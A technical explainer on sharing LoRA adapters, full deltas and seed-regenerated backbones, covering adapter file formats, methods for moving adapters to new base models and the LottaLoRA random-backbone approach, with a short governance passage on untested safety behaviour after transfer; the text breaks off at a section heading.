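# Sharing fine-tuned adapters, weights and seeds separately: how it works and what it means for governance

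## Base models, adapters and seeds

A developer who adapts an AI model to a new task can publish the result whole, as one large set of numbers, or in parts. The usual parts are a base model, which many people may already have, and a small file of changes to it, called an adapter. In a few recent designs, most of the base model can be replaced by a seed, a single integer from which a computer regenerates millions of numbers on demand. How the developer divides the model determines which part holds the learned content, what a recipient must obtain to run the model, and what a developer, a hosting site or a regulator can withhold.

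### Weights, pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model first converts text into lists of numbers. Each layer multiplies those lists by large tables of numbers (matrices), applies a few simple fixed functions and passes the result to the next layer. The entries in the tables are the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights and a description of the architecture can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whatever its licence. More than half of the foundation models commercially available in 2025 were open-weight, according to OECD figures in *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models*.

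Training sets a model's weights. It starts with random values, then repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. The first and most expensive round, pretraining, uses vast collections of text and long runs on large computing clusters. Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026) point out in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* that only a small number of organisations can afford it. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller and narrower set of examples, such as medical questions, replies in a company's style or the tags one person puts on films. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing part of recent progress to "post-training", which includes fine-tuning.

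Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. The difference between the new weights and the old ones is called the delta. It has as many entries as the model has weights, which makes fully fine-tuned models awkward to store and share. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, takes up 350 GB, so a hundred fine-tuned versions would take up about 35 TB. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) used this arithmetic in *LoRA* to argue for a method that needs less storage. Training also takes a lot of GPU memory. Li and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of 16 GB per billion weights, or about 128 GB for a model with 8 billion.

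### Low-rank adaptation

Hu and colleagues guessed that the change a model needs for a new task is much simpler than the model, and they built the guess into the training method. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves a pretrained weight matrix W₀ as it is (engineers call it "frozen") and adds a correction made from two thin matrices, B and A:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r is the rank. The product BA therefore has the same shape as W₀, so the two can be added entry by entry. The constant α sets the strength of the correction, and dividing it by r reduces the retuning needed when the developer tries a different rank.

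If r = 1 and the matrix is 3 by 3, B is a single column, such as (1, 2, 0), and A is a single row, such as (3, 0, 1). Their product has the rows (3, 0, 1), (6, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 0). Six numbers determine all nine entries, but every row has to be a multiple of A. A rank-2 correction can combine two such row patterns and a rank-16 correction can combine sixteen, so a higher rank allows more complex changes but makes the file bigger.

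The saving grows with the size of the matrix. A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries, while a rank-16 adapter for it needs (4096 + 4096) × 16 = 131,072 numbers, 128 times fewer. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), a study of personal adapters on phones, gives figures for a whole model, the small open-weight language model Qwen3-1.7B. A rank-16 adapter on every projection (the weight matrices inside each of the model's 28 layers) has 17.4 million parameters, about 1% of the base model's 1.7 billion. At two bytes per parameter, the adapter takes up 35 MB and the base model about 3.4 GB.

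At the start of training, A holds random values and B holds zeros, so BA is zero and the model behaves exactly like its base. For each input, the layer computes the frozen part and the correction separately and adds the two. Training then uses the error to adjust only A and B. This saves memory as well as storage, because the training software doesn't have to keep running records for the billions of frozen weights. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut training memory from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. With rank 4 and only two kinds of matrix adapted, their saved file was 35 MB. A hundred such adapters plus one shared base would need about 354 GB, instead of 35 TB for a hundred full copies.

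Such a narrow correction lost little performance on the tasks that Hu and colleagues tried. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, they trained 0.3 million numbers on top of RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million weights, and averaged 87.2, compared with 86.4 for full fine-tuning, a figure they took from earlier work. On GPT-3, a rank of one or two could be enough. Most of these tasks were narrow, though, and Hu and colleagues expected harder ones to need more trainable numbers. An adapter also differs from a full fine-tune in more than size. The *LoRA* documentation page from Hugging Face, which runs a popular site for sharing models, cites research arguing that LoRA training adds directions to the weights that have little in common with those already there, and that the model loses some of what it had learned as a result.

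### Inside an adapter file

Sharing adapters separately from their base model is slightly older than LoRA. *AdapterHub* (Pfeiffer, Rücklé and colleagues, 2020) presented a software library and a website for doing this, at a time when researchers rarely released adapters on their own. Its adapters were small extra layers inserted into a frozen network, whereas LoRA adds a correction to the existing matrices, but both take far less storage than the base model. An adapter for one task took as little as 0.9 MB, against 440 MB for BERT-Base, a popular base model of the period. Contributors zipped the trained weights with a configuration file, put the archive on a public server and filled in a form with details of who made the adapter, how, and on which data set. Visitors to the site chose a base model and then saw only the adapters that matched it.

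A widely used format today comes from PEFT, Hugging Face's library for this kind of fine-tuning. According to Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format*, saving an adapter produces a file of weights, a file of settings and a README that loading does not require. The weights file, adapter_model.safetensors, contains two matrices for each weight matrix that the developer adapted. Each has a long label, ending for instance in "layer.0.attention.self.query.lora_A.weight", which works as an address: it gives the layer and the matrix where the numbers belong. The settings file, adapter_config.json, is plain text. Its main entries, with the values from Hugging Face's example for a BERT model, are these:

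| Entry | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| peft_type | LORA | the kind of adapter |
| r | 8 | the rank |
| lora_alpha | 8 | α, the numerator of the scaling factor |
| target_modules | query, value | which matrices receive a correction |
| base_model_name_or_path | bert-base-uncased | the name of the base model |
| revision | null | the version of the base, if anyone recorded it |
| modules_to_save | null | any further parts that the developer trained and saved whole |

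To apply a LoRA adapter correctly, a user needs its scaling rule as well as its matrices. The standard rule multiplies the correction by α/r, which is 1 when the rank r and α are both 16. Rank-stabilised LoRA divides α by the square root of r instead, which gives 4 for the same settings. Loading the adapter under the wrong rule would therefore make the correction either four times as strong as intended or a quarter as strong.

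Loading an adapter requires only the adapter type and the list of modules, not the name of the base model. Hugging Face recommends including the name because it helps other people understand and share the model, but anyone can edit it or leave it out, and the example contains no fingerprint of the base's actual weights. The numbers in the weights file aren't a stable fingerprint of the adapter either, because two files with quite different numbers can make the identical change to a model. For example, doubling every entry of B and halving every entry of A leaves their product the same.

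The adapter does nothing on its own, because its matrices only produce a correction to the result of multiplying by W₀. An ordinary LoRA file omits everything that training left unchanged, which usually includes the table that turns words into numbers and the output layer that turns numbers back into words. The adapter also needs the right base model, because training fitted A and B to the signals that reach each layer of one particular network. Pfeiffer and colleagues warned in 2020 that adapters were not compatible with other models. Chen and colleagues note that Apple's documentation ties adapters for its on-device model to a particular version of that model.

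A developer can remove this dependence by merging the adapter into the base, so the recipient does not have to find the base separately. The software computes W₀ + (α/r)BA once for each adapted matrix and stores the sum in place of W₀. The outputs stay the same apart from rounding, and the model runs a little faster because each layer no longer computes the correction separately. But the file grows to full size (3.4 GB instead of 35 MB in the Qwen example), and the recipient can no longer switch the adapter off or replace it. Serving many merged models also takes more memory, because each is a separate copy, while unmerged adapters can share one base.

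Someone who has the adapter can undo a merge by subtracting (α/r)BA from the merged weights, which recovers the base. PEFT has a command that merges but keeps A and B so that this can be done. Its other merging command, merge_and_unload, discards them and returns an ordinary model. Someone who receives only that model has neither the base nor the adapter. To learn what the fine-tuning changed, they would first have to identify the base and get a copy of it.

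### Seeds

Computers can produce numbers that look random without using chance. A pseudo-random number generator applies a fixed rule repeatedly, and the seed is the number it starts from. Suppose the rule is to multiply by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. With seed 7, the first step gives 38, which leaves 6. The second gives 33, which leaves 1, and the next two results are 8 and 11. Anyone who applies this rule to 7 will always get 6, 1, 8, 11, on any machine. Seed 8 gives 11, 10, 5, 12.

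To turn the sequence into weights, we subtract 8 from each number, divide by 8, and write the results into a 2 by 2 matrix row by row, which gives −0.25 and −0.875 in the top row and 0 and 0.375 in the bottom row. Nobody needs to store or send this matrix, because anyone with the seed and the rules can rebuild it. The toy rule starts to repeat after sixteen numbers, but practical generators run vastly longer, so the same short instructions with a practical generator would fill a 4096 by 4096 matrix, or a thousand such matrices.

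The seed alone is not enough to reconstruct the matrix. If the multiplier is 9 instead of 5, seed 7 gives 2, 5, 0, 3. If the rule stays the same but the matrix is filled column by column, the right numbers land in the wrong places. A published seed needs a reconstruction specification: the architecture, the distribution of the numbers, the generator, the order of the draws, the numerical precision and the software version. *A Little Rank Goes a Long Way* (Hazan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents LottaLoRA, a method that trains adapters on a network regenerated from a seed. The paper notes that PyTorch, JAX and NumPy, three common software frameworks, use different generators, so the same numbers are guaranteed only within a stated framework and version.

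Pretrained weights start as random values, which training then changes in response to data. The original seed can reproduce only those starting values, not the changes made by training.

### Three ways to divide a model

The standard division today is between a pretrained base and an adapter. The base holds what the model learned in pretraining, such as grammar, facts and the capacity to follow an argument, and the adapter holds what it learned in fine-tuning. The adapter is small in bytes, but it can be the sensitive part. Chen and colleagues point out that a personal adapter retains information from the choices of the user whose data trained it, and that an attacker may be able to test whether a given record was in the training data.

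A developer can also publish the full delta, which recipients add to a base they already have. The base still holds the general ability and the delta holds the result of fine-tuning, but the delta's rank is not limited. For the 4096 by 4096 matrix, the delta has all 16.8 million entries, compared with 131,072 for the rank-16 adapter, so this split saves no space. Its advantages are legal and practical. In 2023, several groups used it to release models built on a base they had no licence to redistribute.

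An adapter can also be released with a seed instead of a trained base model. Hazan and colleagues replace W₀ with a random matrix that stays fixed during training. This random backbone, which they call the scaffold, contains no learned information. Everything learned is in the adapter and the few other parts that they train and ship with it, such as the word table and the output layer. Like an ordinary LoRA release, this one pairs a small adapter with a pointer to something larger. But an ordinary adapter depends on a base model that somebody paid to train and might refuse to share, whereas anyone with the seed and the specification can generate the random backbone.

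## Moving an adapter to another base model

Base models change often, and an update can leave every adapter for the old version out of date. Chen and colleagues count at least three changes to Apple's on-device model in roughly a year, up to June 2026. The developer can retrain each adapter on the new base, but that takes computing time and the original training data. *ReLoRA* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a provider with 2,000 adapters, each taking about four hours to retrain on an A100 GPU, so that one update of the base requires roughly 8,000 GPU-hours. The data can be harder to get than the GPUs. A cloud company may have no right to keep its clients' data, a phone may have deleted the record of its owner's choices, and someone who downloaded an adapter from a public site probably never had the data. Several groups have therefore tried to transfer an old adapter, or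 at least its effect, to a new base.

### Why an adapter depends on its base

An adapter's matrices have to fit the weight matrices they correct. If B has 4,096 rows and the matching matrix in the new model has 2,560, the software can't add the correction. The adapter file also names the layer and projection that each pair of matrices corrects, and the new model may lack that layer or projection. Qwen3.5-2B, the successor to Qwen3-1.7B, has 24 layers where the older model has 28. In 18 of the 24, its developers replaced the usual attention mechanism (the part of a layer that combines information from different words) with linear attention, which has different projections, so the attention matrices of an old adapter can't be applied there.

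The vocabulary can also change. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks each one up in a numbered list. That list grew from 151,936 entries to 248,320 between the two Qwen models, and the numbering changed. An ordinary LoRA file contains no word table, so a new vocabulary doesn't stop it from loading. But the layers may receive the same sentence as a different series of tokens. Any method that compares the two models token by token also has to match up the vocabularies first.

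Even when everything fits, the numbers inside the two models may mean different things. Each layer passes a long list of numbers to the next, and training determines what each position in the list stands for. Two separate training runs settle this differently. The toy adapter has B = (1, 2, 0) and A = (3, 0, 1). If its base represents "this text is about medicine" as the signal (1, 0, 0), multiplying by A gives 3, so the correction is 3 times B, or (3, 6, 0). If another model works equally well but represents the same thing as (0, 1, 0), multiplying by A gives 0. The adapter loads into that model without an error message but does nothing for medical text, while a signal in first place triggers the medical correction, whatever that signal stands for in the new model.

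Real models spread such information over many positions, so swapping two entries isn't enough to repair the mismatch. Two random backbones regenerated from the same seed share all their coordinates, so an adapter made for one also works on the other.

How well an adapter fits a new base model depends on how that model is related to the original base. It fits exactly on the same checkpoint (the same saved set of weights). An updated version is the original trained further, so its weight matrices usually have the same shapes, but its internal coordinates have shifted. A pruned model is a larger model with parts removed, and a distilled model is a smaller one trained to imitate a larger one. Both often have layers that still correspond to the original's. An unrelated model comes from a separate training run and shares no coordinates with the original except by chance. Product names are a poor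 guide to these relationships. For the purpose of moving an adapter, Qwen3.5 is closer to an unrelated model than to an update of Qwen3, despite its name.

### Starting from the old adapter after an update

The option that takes the least work after an update is to attach the old adapter unchanged, as an earlier method called PortLLM does. To test this, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned an adapter on Llama 3.1 8B, then continued the base model's pretraining on biomedical papers, then Amazon reviews, then computer science papers, then news articles, saving the model after each round. They attached the same adapter to all four versions and scored them on MMLU, a test with questions from 57 subjects. All four scored lower than the adapter on its original base but higher than the updated base with no adapter. Further pretraining did not always lower the score, since the last version, after all four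 rounds, scored highest of the four. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because news articles resemble the model's original pretraining data.

Chen and colleagues found much the same with a real update, from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which has the same layers and vocabulary but different weights. They had trained personal adapters for 19 people on the older model, each to predict which of 15 tags that person would give a film. Moving the adapters across unchanged cut average accuracy from 58.9% to 51.6%, and predictions got worse for 18 of the 19 people. The moved adapters still did better than a general film-tagging adapter trained for the new base, which scored 44.5%, so they had kept some of their value. Of the answers that had been right before the update, 23% were now wrong, but average accuracy fell by only about 7 points because other answers had become right.

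ReLoRA, the remedy that Xu and colleagues propose, uses the old adapter as the start of a shorter round of training. It first subtracts the old base's weights from the new base's and compresses the difference into two thin matrices of the adapter's rank. It then mixes this with the old adapter:

starting adapter = α × (compressed base change) + β × (old adapter)

The software chooses α and β by trying 20 pairs and scoring each on 512 examples of the task. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which picks each new pair based on the scores so far. It then trains the adapter on the task data, with a penalty that grows as the adapter moves away from its starting point. The penalty is strong at first, to get a usable adapter quickly, and ten times weaker later, to leave room for refinement.

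Across 18 combinations of task and update, the search always set β between 1.4 and 1.9, so the old adapter had to be stronger on the new base than it had been on the old one. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, ReLoRA reached 91% accuracy in 28,802 seconds, while a fresh adapter took 255,328, nearly nine times as long. Six full runs, including the search, took 5,437 minutes instead of 12,628, a smaller saving of 57%. Ordinary fine-tuning that began from the old adapter cut the total by 47%, so most of the saving comes from not starting from scratch. The updates in these timing tests were also fairly mild, because Xu and colleagues lacked the hardware to retrain all the weights and instead made each "new" base by training a rank-64 LoRA on the old one. A vendor's update can change the weights in many more ways.

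In *GRAFT*, Dinh, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to correct the coordinates themselves. Their two bases are Qwen2.5-7B, a text model, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which its developers made by training Qwen2.5-7B further on images. They run the same text through both models, record the numbers that reach each layer (the activations), and fit a matrix T that maps the new model's activations as closely as possible onto the old model's. They calculate T once for each pair of bases and can use it for every adapter. They place T in front of A and keep it fixed while they train A and B on the new task, then multiply T into A to get an ordinary LoRA file for the new base.

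Adapters that started from a moved public adapter had a mean accuracy of 83.3% on ten text tasks, against 82.2% for adapters that started from random values and trained for the same number of steps. The gain was 1.17 points, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 2.23. Leaving T out, which was tested in one of the four task orders, lowered accuracy only from 83.66% to 83.00%, so the coordinates seem to need little correction between such closely related models. For each task, the software picked the public adapter whose description matched best, from a library of 28, and retrained it for that task. The experiment therefore shows that an old adapter is a useful starting point, but not whether its original skill survived the move.

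ReLoRA and GRAFT both need training data for the task, which is exactly what many owners of old adapters don't have.

### Projecting the adapter into the new model's weights

Another family of methods needs no data or training. It relies on singular value decomposition, which breaks a weight matrix into pairs of input and output directions, each with a strength. The matrix turns a signal along an input direction into one along the paired output direction, multiplied by the pair's strength. If two models have similar directions, a change described in terms of one model's directions should also apply to the other.

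Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-X*, build this in from the start. Their adapter cannot add any new directions. It only changes the strengths of the 320 strongest pairs in each matrix, so it takes up 0.16 MB where an ordinary rank-32 LoRA takes up 34 MB. To move it, they compute

ΔW_new = U Uᵀ ΔW_old V Vᵀ

where the columns of U and V are the new model's output and input directions. This keeps the part of the change that lies along those directions and drops the rest. They apply it only where a layer in one model has a close enough counterpart in the other.

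Farhadzadeh and colleagues tested the method on image generators. They trained a style adapter on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and moved it to a smaller model, made by removing some of the original's attention blocks and distilling the rest. On HPSv2, an automatic score for image quality and fit to the prompt, the transferred adapter got 0.307 and one trained directly on the small model got 0.296. An ordinary rank-32 LoRA did much worse after the same projection, scoring 0.247 against 0.315 for direct training. The method therefore depended on a constraint that the developer has to impose before training, so it doesn't help with existing adapters made without it. The transfers also stayed within families of related models. When the researchers computed how difficult a transfer would be between six models, the difficulty was low among relatives of Stable Diffusion v1.5 and among relatives of its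 larger successor SDXL, but higher between the two groups.

The same researchers then removed the constraint. ProLoRA, which Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues (2025) present in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models*, splits an ordinary LoRA into a part that lies along the old model's directions and a part that lies outside them, then projects each into its counterpart in the new model. The most informative test involved adapters that had learned one particular subject, such as somebody's dog or backpack. They moved these from SDXL to SSD-1B, a distilled version of it, and measured the likeness of the images with DINOv2, an image-comparison model:

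| Adapter on SSD-1B | DINOv2 score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.352 |
| Copied from SDXL to the most similar layers | 0.475 |
| Moved with ProLoRA | 0.501 |
| Trained on SSD-1B | 0.539 |

Copying closes about two thirds of the gap between no adapter and a trained one, and ProLoRA closes about four fifths. Copying did slightly better than ProLoRA on a separate measure of how well the image matched the text prompt. The style results, including those for LoRA-X, are harder to interpret because HPSv2 doesn't measure whether a style has transferred. SDXL scored 0.259 on it with no adapter and 0.244 with an origami adapter, so a transfer that had no effect could still have scored well.

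Can projection work between models that have nothing to do with each other? Xia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-LoRA*, say that it can. Their method takes the strongest directions of both models, uses least squares to fit a linear map from one set to the other, and passes the adapter through it. This takes about 20 minutes on an ordinary GPU. They tried it on four small language models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with four question-answering tests each, and report an average relative gain of 0.848% over the bare base model, close to the 0.976% for adapters trained on the target. (The sixteen results in their main comparison actually average about 0.7% and 1.3%.)

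These gains are too small to prove much. In twelve of the sixteen comparisons, the transferred adapter changed accuracy by less than a third of one per cent. Accuracy did improve substantially on one test, ARC-Challenge, where Gemma-2-2B went from 71.4% to 75.2%. But on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, a trained adapter raised Llama-3.2-3B from 56.6% to 60.9%, while the transferred one raised it only to 56.7%. Least squares will also always produce some map, and without running text through the models, there is no check that the directions it pairs have the same function in both.

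Chen and colleagues tried a related weight-mapping method, LoRASuite, to move an adapter from Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini. They wrote their own version from the published equations because the released code did not support these models. The mapped adapter got 8.9% of film tags right, while Phi-4-mini with no adapter got 26.3%.

### Training a new adapter to imitate the old model

If the old adapter still runs on the old base, its owner can use the two together to answer questions, then train a new adapter for the new base on those answers. This is called distillation, and it works even if the two models' layers don't match, because the new adapter is trained on text or labels. Finding suitable questions is difficult once the original data is gone.

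Wang, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Trans-LoRA*, have the new model write them. The procedure has four steps:

1. While the real data is still available, the developer trains the adapter and also a filter, a second adapter that learns to tell real task prompts from machine-written ones.
2. After the base changes, the new model writes prompts modelled on five saved examples.
3. The filter throws out the prompts that it classifies as machine-written.
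4. The old model, with its adapter, answers the remaining prompts, and the new adapter trains on those answers.

The transfer worked between model families. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 reasoning tasks, Llama-2-7B with adapters scored 43.3% and Gemma-7B without adapters scored 37.8%. Gemma-7B with the transferred adapters scored 44.1% or 45.4%, depending on which model served as the filter. On MMLU, the transfer improved Gemma's score by less than a point, which Wang and colleagues attributed to MMLU testing knowledge from pretraining. Scores also varied with the choice of prompts. In a transfer from Llama-2-7B to Llama-2-13B, the score was 37.3% with random Wikipedia text, 39.8% with the five examples alone, 42.0% with unfiltered prompts and 43.4% with filtered prompts. Each task took about ten hours on one GPU.

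Wang and colleagues call the transfer "lossless", meaning that the result matches or beats both the old adapted model and the new base model alone. Their main results don't include an adapter trained on the new base with the original data, so it is unclear how much a developer who still had that data would gain by retraining. The filter is also a practical obstacle, because someone has to train it while the original data is still available, and few downloaded adapters will come with one. The filter may not be essential, since it changed accuracy by 0 to 0.6 points when Chen and colleagues adapted it to their film-tagging task.

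Their own system, Heirloom, moves an adapter to a new base model entirely on a phone. The phone stores the film descriptions its owner has tagged, but not the tags. When the base model is upgraded, the phone runs the old personal model on up to 128 of these descriptions and records 15 probabilities for each, one per tag. It then unloads the old base, loads the new one, and trains an adapter to produce the same probabilities, so it never has to hold both bases in memory. Because Heirloom compares probabilities for tags instead of tokens, the two bases can have different vocabularies. The new adapter starts from a general film-tagging adapter that the phone's vendor supplies.

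| Upgrade | Old personal model | New base, general adapter | Heirloom | Retrained with the owner's tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | 54.3% | 38.9% | 56.2% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | 58.9% | 46.7% | 59.5% | 61.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini | 57.0% | 43.3% | 56.7% | 57.2% |

The differences between Heirloom and retraining are within the margin of error. A control run shows that the personal information came from the old personal model. When Chen and colleagues replaced that model with the old general one and kept everything else the same, accuracy was only 43% to 44%. For the 4B upgrade, Heirloom took 38 minutes on a OnePlus 15 and used 20% of the battery, while retraining with the tags used about 5%.

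Heirloom did less well on open-ended tasks. For headlines in the owner's style, it roughly preserved the old model's quality, while retraining on the owner's headlines raised it. Even in film tagging, 13% to 15% of the answers that had been right before the upgrade were wrong after it.

### Turning the adapter into a document

A written instruction has none of these compatibility problems. Any language model can take it in its prompt, including models available only through an API, where outsiders can't attach an adapter. Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) asked in *From LoRA to Language* whether one could work backwards from an adapter to a "skill document", a page or two of instructions for a type of task.

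The main test used ALFWorld, a text game in which the player does household chores such as heating a mug and putting it on a shelf. A LoRA trained on expert games raised Qwen2.5-7B's win rate on 134 new games from 25% to 81%. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 5.5 then played games using the model with and without the adapter, looked at where the actions differed, and wrote up to about 800 words of advice. The documents from six such sessions raised the unadapted model's win rate to 58% on average.

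The researchers chose one session's document based on its results on practice games and gave it unchanged to models that cannot load the LoRA. Adding the document to the prompt raised the success rate of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.052 to 0.545 and that of Qwen3.5-4B from 0.022 to 0.664. Both rates were below the 0.813 that the LoRA reached on its original base model.

The adapter may not account for all of these large gains. Part of the improvement was in formatting, because both models had been failing mostly by typing commands that the game does not accept, and any set of instructions helps with that. When Swadha and colleagues gave the agent an adapter from a different task, it did nearly as well, and its documents raised Qwen2.5-7B to 52%. A capable AI can also work out sensible household behaviour for itself. With a stronger writing model and five rounds of feedback on wins and losses, documents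 written without any adapter did as well as those written with one, and about as well on other models.

The adapter mattered when its content was arbitrary. One adapter converted commands for Docker, a tool for packaging software, into configuration files, using conventions that nobody could guess. Documents written from it gave exactly the right output 21% of the time, and documents written from a wrong adapter never did. Even then, a document may not be enough to transfer the behavior. Swadha and colleagues trained two more ALFWorld adapters, each with a pointless extra habit, such as checking the inventory just before the winning move. The agent's documents stated the right habit in 10 of 12 sessions, but Qwen2.5-7B won while following it in only 0.5% of games for one habit and 5.3% for the other.

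### What "portable" means

The methods differ a good deal in what they ask of the person moving the adapter.

| Method | Bases in the tests described | Task data at the time of the move | Training at the time of the move | Preparation in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attach unchanged | updated version | none | none | none |
| ReLoRA | updated version | labelled examples | yes | none |
| GRAFT | version with added vision | labelled examples | yes | none |
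| LoRA-X | updated and distilled image models | none | none | a special kind of adapter |
| ProLoRA | updated and distilled image models | none | none | none |
| Cross-LoRA | unrelated language models | none | none | none |
| Trans-LoRA | larger relative, unrelated model | five examples | yes | a filter |
| Heirloom | next generation | prompts without answers | yes | none |
| Skill document | unrelated models | practice tasks | none | none |

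Every method in the table except plain attachment also uses the old base model, either to compare its weights with the new ones or to run it. If the vendor has withdrawn the old model and nobody kept a copy, the adapter file alone is not enough to use these methods.

An adapter is fully portable on the same checkpoint. Anyone who has that base gets the same results from the same file, apart from rounding. On an updated version, the file will probably load and keep part of its effect, but developers can only find out how much by testing it. For distilled image models, a projected adapter can keep much of its effect without retraining. Between unrelated models, the better evidence is for transferring behaviour on one kind of task, using a new adapter or a page of text instead of the original file. A developer who calls an adapter portable should say which of these cases they mean and name the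 versions they tested.

They should also say what they tested for. The evaluations described here measure accuracy, changed answers, similarity to the owner's headlines, image quality and games won. None checks whether the model still refuses harmful requests after the move or has become easier to misuse. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that language models can produce harmful content and say they rely on the models' makers to deal with it.

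Task accuracy is a weak substitute for such a check. Suppose a clinic's adapter has trained its model to answer questions about appointments and decline questions about drug doses. Distillation on ordinary appointment questions would transfer the first behavior but might well lose the second, without changing the accuracy score. ReLoRA has a similar problem because it sets the old adapter's strength purely by task performance. If the old adapter had weakened the base model's refusals, scaling it to 1.9 times its original strength might weaken them further, and the procedure would not detect this.

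## Training adapters on a random network rebuilt from a seed

An ordinary adapter goes out of date because someone else owns the trained base model and keeps changing it. LottaLoRA, which Hazan and colleagues published in April 2026, instead attaches the adapter to a random network that anyone can rebuild from a seed. The adapter and a few other trained parts must then hold everything the model learns, including what pretraining would normally provide. This method comes close to full training on small tasks but falls well short on language, where a small, fully trained model predicts text better and takes up less space.

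### How the method works

LottaLoRA computes each layer's output as

h_out = βW_seed h_in + (α/r)BA h_in

where h_in is the list of numbers that enters the layer and h_out the list that leaves it. The random matrix W_seed replaces the pretrained W₀ of ordinary LoRA, while A, B, α and r mean the same as before. The new term is β, a single trained number that turns the random part up or down. It starts at 1, and training can move it to any value, including zero, which would switch the random part off.

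The 2 by 2 matrix generated earlier from seed 7 can serve as W_seed. Its rows are (−0.25, −0.875) and (0, 0.375), so it turns the signal (1, 0) into (−0.25, 0). A rank-1 adapter with B = (1, 2), A = (3, 0) and α/r = 1 turns the same signal into (3, 6). With β = 1 the layer outputs the sum, (2.75, 6), and with β = 0.5 it outputs (2.875, 6).

The training procedure has five steps:

1. Start the generator with the seed, draw W_seed for each layer in order, and freeze it.
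2. Fill A with random values and B with zeros, and set β to 1.
3. Add the parts that will be trained in full, such as the word table and the output layer.
4. Train A, B, β and these extra parts in the usual way.
5. Save everything except the random matrices.

Because B starts at zero, the first outputs come from the random matrices and are useless, whereas an ordinary LoRA model starts as good as its base. The random entries also need the right spread. Each output of a layer is a sum over all its inputs, so if the entries are too large, the signal grows from layer to layer. Dividing the entries by the square root of the number of inputs prevents this. Without that step, one deep network began training with a loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) of about 1.7 × 10¹¹.

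At a high enough rank, BA can equal any matrix, including the difference between a fully trained matrix and the random one. But for a 4096 by 4096 matrix this could take a rank of 4096, and A and B would then have twice as many entries as the matrix itself, so the method is useful only if a much lower rank is enough. LoRA had been applied to frozen random networks before 2026, in some of the experiments in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2023). Since the early 2000s, researchers in reservoir computing have also used fixed random networks, training only a final layer to read the network's state. Hazan and colleagues present LottaLoRA as a relative of that approach, with a trained correction at every layer.

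The published model has five parts. These are the contents for the largest language model they trained:

| Part | Contents | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | one integer | 8 bytes |
| Architecture | 34 layers, each 1,664 numbers wide, and so on | a few lines of text |
| Initialisation specification | the distribution of the random numbers and its spread | a few lines of text |
| Adapter | A, B and β for each adapted matrix, 3.6 million numbers | 7 MB |
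| Trained head or embeddings | the word table, 53.2 million numbers | 102 MB |

The recipient also needs to know the generator and software version. The fifth part could be smaller if the developer replaced the output layer with a random matrix and an adapter. On handwritten digits, this lowered accuracy by at least 18 points in the worst case at rank 1, but by about one point or less from rank 4 upwards. Nobody has tested it on the word table of a language model, where it would save the most space.

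### Whether the random numbers help

Most of the evidence about the role of the backbone comes from MNIST, a standard dataset of small handwritten-digit images. Training all 575,050 parameters of a network with four hidden layers gave 98.4% accuracy. A rank-8 adapter on a random backbone reached 96.8% with 21,774 trained parameters, and a rank-32 adapter reached 97.8%.

Hazan and colleagues then drew the backbone from 22 distributions. Some were smooth bell curves, some produced occasional extreme values, some contained many zeros, and one allowed only two values, so each weight needed a single bit. At rank 8, average accuracy was between 96.24% and 96.44% for all 22, and they concluded that the particular random values don't matter. This is less impressive because accuracy at rank 8 was also 96.3% when they filled the backbone with zeros, leaving only the adapter and the other trained parts.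 The network can read digits equally well with no backbone, so the choice of distribution can hardly make a difference.

They also redrew the random matrices during training. The figures for the all-zero backbone come from a separate set of runs:

| Backbone during training | Accuracy at rank 2 | Accuracy at rank 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 92.6% | 96.8% |
| Redrawn after each pass through the data | 68.0% | 95.5% |
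| Two different backbones per update | 42.5% | 91.2% |
| Four different backbones per batch | 41.5% | 56.3% |
| All zeros | 91.0% | 96.3% |

Hazan and colleagues call the collapse their sharpest evidence that the backbone is "structurally necessary". The last row contradicts this on MNIST, where a changing backbone is worse than both a fixed one and none at all. The experiment shows that an adapter learns less well when the numbers around it keep changing, especially at low rank, which would be true whether or not a fixed backbone helped.

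The trained values of β are slightly better evidence. With fixed backbones, β stayed positive everywhere, with a median of about 0.91 in the language models. Since β starts at 1, a value near 1 might only mean that training barely changed it. But in a second experiment, on a model controlling a simulated running robot, β fell below 0.001 when the backbone kept changing and averaged 0.48 when it was fixed. Training can therefore switch off an unhelpful backbone, and it didn't do so when the backbone was fixed.

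A random backbone also seems to help when the adapter is very small. At rank 1 on MNIST, networks scored between 85.1% and 89.3% with a random backbone and averaged 82.9% with an all-zero one. Hazan and colleagues report the all-zero test only for MNIST, so it is unknown how much the random numbers help on harder tasks.

### One adapter, three seeds

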